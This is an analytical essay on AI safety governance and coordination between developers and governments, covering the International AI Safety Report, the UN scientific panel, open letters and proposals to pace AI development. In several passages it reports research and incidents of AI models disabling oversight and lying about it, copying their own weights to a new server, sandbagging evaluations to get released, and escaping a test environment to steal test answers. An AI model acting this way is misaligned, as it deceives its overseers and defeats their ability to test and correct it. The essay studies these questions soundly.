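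Those who think the drift did damage can argue that a public refusal creates common knowledge as effectively as a public endorsement. Governments all heard Vance in Paris and Trump in Shenzhen, and knew that the others had heard them too. In the two-developer example with a danger of 0.25, each side needs to be 30 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it will do the same. Suppose two governments in that position are each 35 per cent sure, and a speech reduces both estimates to 25 per cent. Neither will now hold back, and each can work out that the other won't. The same remark made in private might have affected only one of them.

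On this reading, the New Delhi endorsements make things worse, because they show what the United States was willing to sign after it turned down the Paris text. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed New Delhi as a "decisive shift" away from "theoretical hazards". Anyone who had hoped for joint limits could agree that the summit marked this shift but regret it.

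The Paris refusals are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, because the text the United States refused to sign did not say that AI could be catastrophic. What American leaders have said since is stronger evidence, but they have mainly rejected international rules and joint work on safety. A government could reject both and still think the technology dangerous, for example if it expected its rival to cheat.

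The recognition of danger has probably survived better than any expectation of restraint. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and none has taken that back. But they never agreed to limit its development, and the United States has since told the others repeatedly that it opposes global limits. The lack of agreement on limits matters more for restraint than the shared recognition of danger, since fear alone does not stop rivals from racing. At the Geneva summit, governments could easily test whether that recognition still holds by proposing to copy the Bletchley sentence on catastrophic harm into a new text, because everyone would see who objected.

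## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest result of the promises governments made at Bletchley, where they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks. It is far longer than the 2023 statement on extinction, and scientists wrote it, rather than executives or diplomats. If it works as intended, an official in Beijing and an executive in San Francisco can start from the same evidence and know that the other has it too, even if they disagree about what to do.

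### How the report is made

As host of the Bletchley summit, the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the report and provided a secretariat from its AI Safety Institute. The government says on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that it will run the secretariat until the report has a long-term international home, and that neither governments nor companies influenced the content.

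Bengio and colleagues describe how the 2026 edition is written. A team of more than 30 writes the drafts, and outside specialists comment on their own subjects. A combined draft then goes to the panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The panel "provided technical feedback only". The writers accept comments where they think it appropriate, and the chair has ultimate responsibility. A government can object to a sentence through its nominee but cannot remove it.

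The rule against policy recommendations makes it easier for governments with very different policies to take part. The International AI Safety Report describes trade-offs but leaves the choice to policymakers. It notes, for example, that keeping AI out of critical systems may mean losing some of its benefits, while letting it in may add to the danger if safeguards fail.

These rules protect the scientists' independence, but they make it hard to tell whose beliefs the report expresses. According to its disclaimer, the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* does not represent the views of its chair or any individual contributor. The 2023 statement showed what each signatory believed. The report provides much better evidence about AI, but readers learn less from it about what any particular person thinks.

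The lists of company reviewers reveal more about developers. Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, reviewed both full editions, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI is listed only for 2026, and the Chinese developer Zhipu only for 2025. Reviewers may not agree with the report, but each American company can be fairly sure that people at the others have read the evidence. They have less reason to assume this of their Chinese competitors, none of which is on the latest list.

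### Five publications in under two years

The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), appeared in May, in time for the Seoul summit. Its 75 contributors wrote that a scientific consensus on the risks "is still being forged", so they often did not put forward confident views. The first full edition, with 96 contributors, followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

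The text of the International AI Safety Report was finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced early test results for a model called o3, and Bengio added a note at the front. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He told readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written.

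Two shorter updates came out in autumn 2025, and the second full edition followed in February 2026. It had more than 100 contributors and drew on evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. No later edition seems to have appeared. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a paper from November 2026, still cites the February edition.

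### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 edition is meant to help policymakers with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious damage if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Whether governments should act against a possible danger now or wait for more evidence depends partly on how likely waiting is to make them too late. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, in which case it will cost 20 if nobody prevents it. A safeguard costs 1 and always works if adopted in time. Governments can adopt it now or wait a year to find out whether the danger is real. If *r* is the chance that waiting makes them too late, the expected cost of waiting is 0.1 × (20*r* + 1 − *r*). This is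 more than 1, the cost of acting now, when *r* is above about 0.47. So if there is an even chance that next year will be too late, it is slightly better to act now, although the danger is probably not real.

But early safeguards may not work, because nobody yet understands the problem. Suppose a safeguard adopted now has an even chance of working, and one adopted next year is certain to work if there is still time. Acting now then has a higher expected loss than waiting, unless waiting is certain to be too late, in which case the expected losses are equal.

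Two governments can therefore agree on how likely the danger is and still disagree about whether to act. For example, one may think that early rules rarely work, and the other that little time is left. A developer with a commercial reason to wait can also cite the thin evidence, and its rivals cannot easily tell whether it is being careful or making an excuse.

### Loss of control

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think a loss of control could end in "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but they do not adopt this view as a finding. The wording is still far more explicit than the "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration, and an expert nominated by China had the chance to comment on it.

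The International AI Safety Report lists three conditions for a loss of control. AI systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to power grids or cloud computing. Researchers have seen early signs of these capabilities in the laboratory. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. In one study, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) as its own, and the model copied them to a new server.

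These were contrived situations, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and his colleagues therefore concluded that the models of 2025 could not cause a loss of control. They added that the length of task an AI agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this conclusion did not extend to later models.

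The International AI Safety Report states that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts consider such scenarios implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think the scenarios are likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe they could be. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. It does not estimate how many experts hold each view.

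A developer that puts the danger at 5 per cent and one that puts it at 25 per cent could both find support in this chapter. Each can tell from it that the other has read about the possibility of extinction, but not how seriously the other takes that possibility. The International AI Safety Report also says it is hard to determine at what threshold a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory. Uncertainty about a threshold destroyed cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, and two years of scientific work had not removed it for AI.

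### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

The evidence of what AI models know about biological weapons is stronger than the evidence of what people could do with that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Models can also supply some of the practical know-how that people usually gain only through laboratory work. But some experts argue that a novice would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complicated procedures.

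Researchers cannot settle by direct experiment whether AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons, because running the test or publishing the results could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons. They use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and much of the other relevant data is classified. The most persuasive evidence may therefore have to stay secret, though common knowledge depends on evidence that everyone can see.

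The evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks includes actual crimes. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion. In a competition run by a US defence research agency, an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. But the International AI Safety Report found no account of an AI system carrying out a whole attack by itself, and it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

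The February edition's description of what AI could do in this field was out of date within five months. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reported that in spring 2026, preview models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system famous for its security. It also reported that the best score on a test of reproducing known flaws in real software had risen from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in a year.

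### Whether safety tests can be trusted

Bengio and colleagues also found that testing models before release had become less reliable. More models could distinguish tests from real use, and more found loopholes that let them score well without doing what the testers intended. In some experiments, models did worse than usual on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. In its written reasoning during an evaluation, o3 considered doing badly on purpose so that its developers would release it.

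Training models not to behave this way has reduced the behaviour but not eliminated it, and penalising it can lead a model to hide it better. The report's experts disagree less about this than about loss of control. Researchers outside the companies have confirmed the finding in existing models.

That a model may score below its real ability matters for coordination as well as safety, because a test result is the obvious signal for rival developers to stop. A developer could honestly pass the agreed test with a model that is too dangerous to release. Its rivals would also have a new reason for suspicion, because they could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model, a deceptive one or a careless test. The United Nations panel adds that companies mostly design the safety tests for their own models and decide which results to share with governments. It concludes that without independent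 assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

### What a government's backing means

*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) described the second edition as "backed by" its panel of experts. News reports often said that the countries themselves backed it. But a government does not endorse each finding by nominating a panellist, and the panel as a body endorses no policy.

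The United States gave this limited support at first, but withheld it from the 2026 edition. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the January 2025 edition, published the month President Biden left office. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of the two updates, still listed 30 countries that autumn. The February 2026 edition lists 29, the same countries without the United States. When it came out, Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions but declined to put its name to the final one. China and the European Union stayed on the list.

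The American government did not explain its refusal. It may have objected to the findings, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general, since it had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what American officials think of the danger. It is better evidence of how little they were willing to do with other countries, because staying on the list would have committed them to nothing.

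The refusal damaged the report's value as a public signal between governments, although the text was unchanged and many contributors still came from American universities and research groups. A Chinese official who could see in January 2025 that the United States and China were both taking part could see a year later that the United States had pulled out, and that every other government could see this too.

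Warmer support did not always lead to much either. India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords to the 2026 edition. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and drew attention to "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards if a model shows a particular dangerous capability. Later that month his government hosted the New Delhi summit, where the organisers planned to showcase the report. The governments' declaration from the summit does not contain the word "safety", so it does not mention the report by name.

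### The United Nations panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel, which published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chairs are Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The UN lists 40 members, including two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. They serve in a personal capacity, so having American members does not mean that Washington supports the panel. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States came out strongly against all multilateral AI governance initiatives the day before the UN launched its talks on the subject.

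The panel has a wider remit than the International AI Safety Report in most respects. Its members cover schools, farming, languages, children and human rights as well as the dangers of advanced systems, and they aim to weigh benefits alongside risks. But the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI, so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons and any biological or chemical risk in the military domain, which is a large gap in an account of catastrophe.

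The panel is in one way bolder about catastrophic risk than Bengio's other team. Its executive summary states that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without attributing this to "some experts". It adds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. But the summary does not mention extinction, and most of its examples are of misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks and biotechnology. The panel also cannot yet say with confidence how large the biological threat from terrorists and other private groups is.

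The panel describes its report as "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Some press coverage sounded more certain. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the panel had warned there was no guarantee against catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) attributed very similar words to Bengio personally, in a statement for the press release. The closest line in the executive summary makes the narrower claim that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions.

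Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. Bengio leads one and jointly leads the other, and several people have worked on both, including the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran. The UN panel also cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma.

The UN report's main advantage is its audience. Brookings notes that it informed a meeting in Geneva to which the UN invited all 193 member states, many of which had no part in the Bletchley process. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know." This comes close to announcing common knowledge, but what is known is that catastrophe is possible and that scientists cannot say how likely it is. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a second meeting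 in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

### Did agreement among scientists lead to restraint before?

People who want a scientific body for AI often point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Scientists write its reports, but governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe the human influence on the climate before settling on "discernible". The procedure is slow and can weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later, and every other government knows this.

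The International AI Safety Report can discuss human extinction because no government can veto the passage, but this also means that no government has accepted it. Under Bengio's procedure, American officials who disliked the 2026 edition could only take their country's name off, whereas the IPCC's procedure would have let them hold out for milder wording.

The IPCC also gives some terms fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent. The International AI Safety Report mostly relies on ordinary phrases such as "some experts" and "substantial uncertainty". That is probably the honest choice when the evidence is so thin, but readers may take these phrases to mean very different probabilities.

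Even a consensus that governments approved did not produce much restraint on carbon emissions. The IPCC issued its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Some countries have cut theirs, and emissions might have grown faster without the science. But a country benefits from the fuel it burns while the damage falls on everyone, and agreeing about the damage does not remove that incentive.

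The ozone layer is the more hopeful precedent. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had linked a measured loss of ozone to CFCs.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Soon afterwards, a large international assessment gave negotiators a common account of what CFCs were likely to do if production kept growing. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze CFC production and then halve it by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, because aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica during the weeks of the final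 negotiations. In March 1988, another scientific panel confirmed that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to phase them out.

Governments signed the treaty after scientists agreed on how CFCs could do harm, but before there was proof that they were already doing it. That proof later led to much deeper cuts. Governments faced their own evidence dilemma in 1987 and acted early, setting a modest limit that they could tighten as they learned more. They also required new scientific assessments at least every four years to guide those decisions. The AI reports provide regular assessments too, but they are not tied to a limit that governments can adjust.

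Other conditions favoured the ozone treaty. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so joining was in a country's own interest once enough others had joined. A few companies dominate frontier AI too, but they have no safer product that would earn them as much, and no AI treaty penalises a country for not joining.

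### Objections to seeking consensus

One objection is that seeking consensus plays down the worst possibilities. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues made this complaint about the IPCC in *Science* in 2007. That year's IPCC projections of sea-level rise left out possible rapid ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists could not agree on how to model it, even though coastal cities most needed to know about that possibility. A report on AI that included only what everyone accepted would omit the chapter on loss of control.

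Bengio has, in effect, responded by publishing the disagreement. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". This keeps readers aware of the extreme cases, but it weakens the claim that the report expresses a consensus. The contributors agree on much of the evidence and on which questions are open, but not on how dangerous AI will be.

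Sceptics have the opposite worry, that a long, official-looking document lends authority to speculation. The evidence on loss of control comes largely from theory and from laboratory tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Bengio, who has the final say, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But he included people who doubt the most alarming claims. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to both full editions, though advisers have no veto, and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. The two are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive gradually.

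Publishing disagreement also makes coordination harder, because every developer learns that its rivals can cite respectable scientists to justify carrying on. Leaving the disagreement out would not solve this, though a worried company might prefer it, because rivals would know about the sceptics anyway. Once they noticed the omission, they would have less reason to trust the findings on which scientists do agree, such as that safety tests are becoming less reliable.

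## Later statements that ask for limits on development

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but Bengio and his co-authors are free to make them elsewhere. In the autumn of 2025 Bengio signed two public documents that asked governments to forbid certain kinds of AI. Both went further than the 2023 statement he had signed, which asked only that reducing the risk of extinction be a priority.

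### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval, but they left governments to choose the lines. Less than a month before the deadline, no such agreement is in sight.

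In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until the public strongly supported the work and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, soon reported more than 29,000 signatures.

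Hinton and Bengio signed both documents, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had joined them in signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed neither. They may have wanted to build superintelligence, or doubted that governments could enforce a ban on every rival. Either way, other developers could see that three leaders who had publicly acknowledged the risk had not endorsed these limits. American legislators have since proposed a ban on superintelligence, but the companies' staff asked for milder measures.

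### Asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI systems that do AI research. If each model can do much of the work of designing and training the next, progress could speed up sharply. The signatories saw "a real risk" that this progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this work.

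The AI workers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not specify the tools needed for this, but a way to check whether a rival had really slowed down would be one of the most useful.

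The signatories also admitted why no company would act first. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treated this as a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories did not say what a company would do if it were sure its rivals were holding back, so it may equally be an assurance game. The tools would be useful in either case.

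John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His reason is similar to the purpose the Center for AI Safety stated in 2023, but more specific. Agreeing that such mechanisms may be needed is much weaker than being willing to use them.

### Who signed

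The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Meta's leaders were not on the 2023 list, so Zhao's signature partly filled that gap. Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was the one conspicuous absence, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

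Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough because some Google signatories work outside DeepMind, and the staff totals include people who do no research, such as recruiters and salespeople. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior employees, and notes that far more than 4 per cent of the biggest names signed. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement or may not have seen it before it came out.

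*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Their colleagues could learn that more people agreed with them, but not who those people were. Only 18 signatories in this copy were from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so at most 18 worked for Chinese developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI was more guarded, writing that the world may need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future", much the same phrase it had used in 2023.

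A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they pressure managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. In this case the managers of two companies already agreed, and the employees were trying to influence a government that had little reason to listen to them.

The timing also makes the signatures harder to interpret. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Some employees may have signed because of that incident and may be less worried a year later.

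### Was the wording too soft?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, criticised the statement clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced. The signatories began by saying that AI could help create a much better future, but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares thought that was an odd way to describe a dispute in which some experts put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it above 90. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close immediately.

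He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models hacking companies, while the signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. He thought security measures and oversight would be futile once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have written that society may need the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

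Soares nonetheless called the statement progress and welcomed its clarity about automated research. Mowshowitz agreed with much of the criticism but defended the wording, arguing that "stop" would have driven away many signatories.

The Center for AI Safety had also chosen less blunt wording in 2023 to attract more signatures, so rivals cannot tell whether a signatory puts the danger at 2 per cent or 90. But Mowshowitz took the number of signatures as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought. A blunter text with 200 signatures might not have changed anyone's beliefs about what others believed.

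### Four company heads endorse a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all publicly supported a slower pace of AI development, a milder step than the pause Grace had imagined the four of them agreeing on. That morning, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The other three backed him within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

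Amodei wrote in his essay that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. He had since come to believe that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be the easiest of these agreements to reach, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be much harder.

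Amodei committed Anthropic only to the evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. This is the mildest form of restraint, since evaluators can monitor a company without slowing it down. The limits on progress remained a proposal, and Amodei argued that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese ones. Nobody knows exactly how long that lead is, so his rivals could not work out how much restraint he was offering.

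In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the writer Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, because those supervisors have the threat of government penalties behind them.

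Altman said that OpenAI would put off its share sale beyond 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Such a delay can be expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than an essay, although companies also postpone share sales for commercial reasons.

### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Some American politicians welcomed the employees' request. Gottheimer, a member of Congress, backed it within a week in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The Trump administration was much less receptive. In early September the Treasury answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The day after the four company heads agreed, Trump said critics were raising "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins", as Romoser,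 McGraw and Ramkumar reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (2026).

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, also said a company that believed its technology was unsafe could simply stop, according to *白宫反问AI公司* from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026).

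Kratsios's point is fair when applied to a company that thinks its next model is unsafe whatever its rivals do. But he did not address the July signatories' complaint that anyone who slows down alone falls behind competitors. A company that accepted Sacks's dare would show that it meant what it said, but it might also lose to its rivals.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) noted that the accord created no binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The president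 thus publicly supported the companies' inspecting themselves but not a joint slowdown.

No Chinese official appears to have answered the employees, who had addressed their request to Washington. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". Xi came closest to a reply that month, when he called for AI to stay under human control. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position with Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) had urged both governments to discuss pacing at their September talks. The two governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel, but no limit on development.

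### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

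The same organisation that had collected Amodei's signature three years earlier to show that AI developers were worried was now publicising a gap between what his company said and what it did. The signatories included Steven Pinker, who helped run the experiment with the butcher and the baker, and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The signatures therefore show agreement that the company was inconsistent, but not a shared belief about the danger.

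Public criticism of this kind can make companies' promises more credible. A company that expects embarrassment if it drops a pledge has a reason to keep its next one, and its rivals have a reason to believe it will. But companies may also learn to promise less, because a developer that never offered to pause can't be criticized for withdrawing the offer.

The dropped pledge alone is weak evidence that Anthropic stopped worrying. A unilateral commitment to pause means holding back even if rivals race, which in the two-developer example is the worse choice at any level of danger. A company that was still worried but no longer trusted its rivals to hold back might drop such a pledge, and so might a company that had stopped worrying. If Anthropic replaced the pledge with a conditional one, outsiders would have some way to tell which explanation was right.

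Anthropic's fullest answer to the charge that it is racing is in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from the same month. Amodei argues that a leading company can spread good practices because recruits and customers reward them and competitors then copy them. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He proposes laws, including speed limits on self-improving AI, and calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

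Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Rivals cannot observe what Anthropic believes, so they cannot tell when this promise should take effect or whether Anthropic has broken it.

### A limit that rivals could measure

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

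Pachocki suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gives the first of two words a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the square root of the product is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model's predictions are then as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. For *n* words, the calculation uses the *n*th root.

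Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. This training can make a model much better at programming, for instance, without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

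Kaplan's objections are serious, but the proposal addresses a weakness of the earlier documents. Neither the 2023 pause letter nor the summit texts gave developers a measurable threshold. A threshold that two companies can both calculate would at least let each see whether the other had exceeded it.

But developers would still be tempted to cheat on an agreed limit. Nobody knows at what perplexity catastrophe begins, so a developer that went slightly past the limit would add only slightly to the danger, as a student did by holding back one chip in Barrett and Dannenberg's games with an uncertain threshold. The companies would therefore need a way to inspect one another.

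### What a conditional commitment would have to add

Since September 2026 it has been common knowledge among the leading American developers that their four best-known heads all say they favour a slower pace, but not that any of them would hold back if the others did. They have endorsed a direction, promised evaluators and debated a measure, though none of these is a promise to slow down on stated terms.

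The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests how such a framework could work. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would resume only once they had adequate safeguards. In an expert survey that the proposal cites, 93 per cent of 51 respondents thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

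To turn their September statements into a conditional commitment, the four companies would have to specify which developers must sign before it takes effect and what test result would trigger it. They would also have to specify what work would stop, including work on models they never release.

They would also need inspectors, though the inspectors might not have to catch most cheats. At a danger of 0.10, each of the two developers gets 6 if both hold, and a developer that races secretly gets 7. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other developer to start racing too, which leaves each with 1.6. Cheating is then worth 7(1 − *d*) + 1.6*d*, which is less than 6 when *d* is above about 0.19. At a danger of 0.05, inspectors would need to catch about 44 per cent of cheats. Embedded evaluators might achieve either rate, provided they could report what they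 found to rival companies.

Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, whereas Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. They may have had different measures in mind. A company can invite evaluators on its own, but an agreement among competitors to limit what they develop is the kind that competition authorities investigate.

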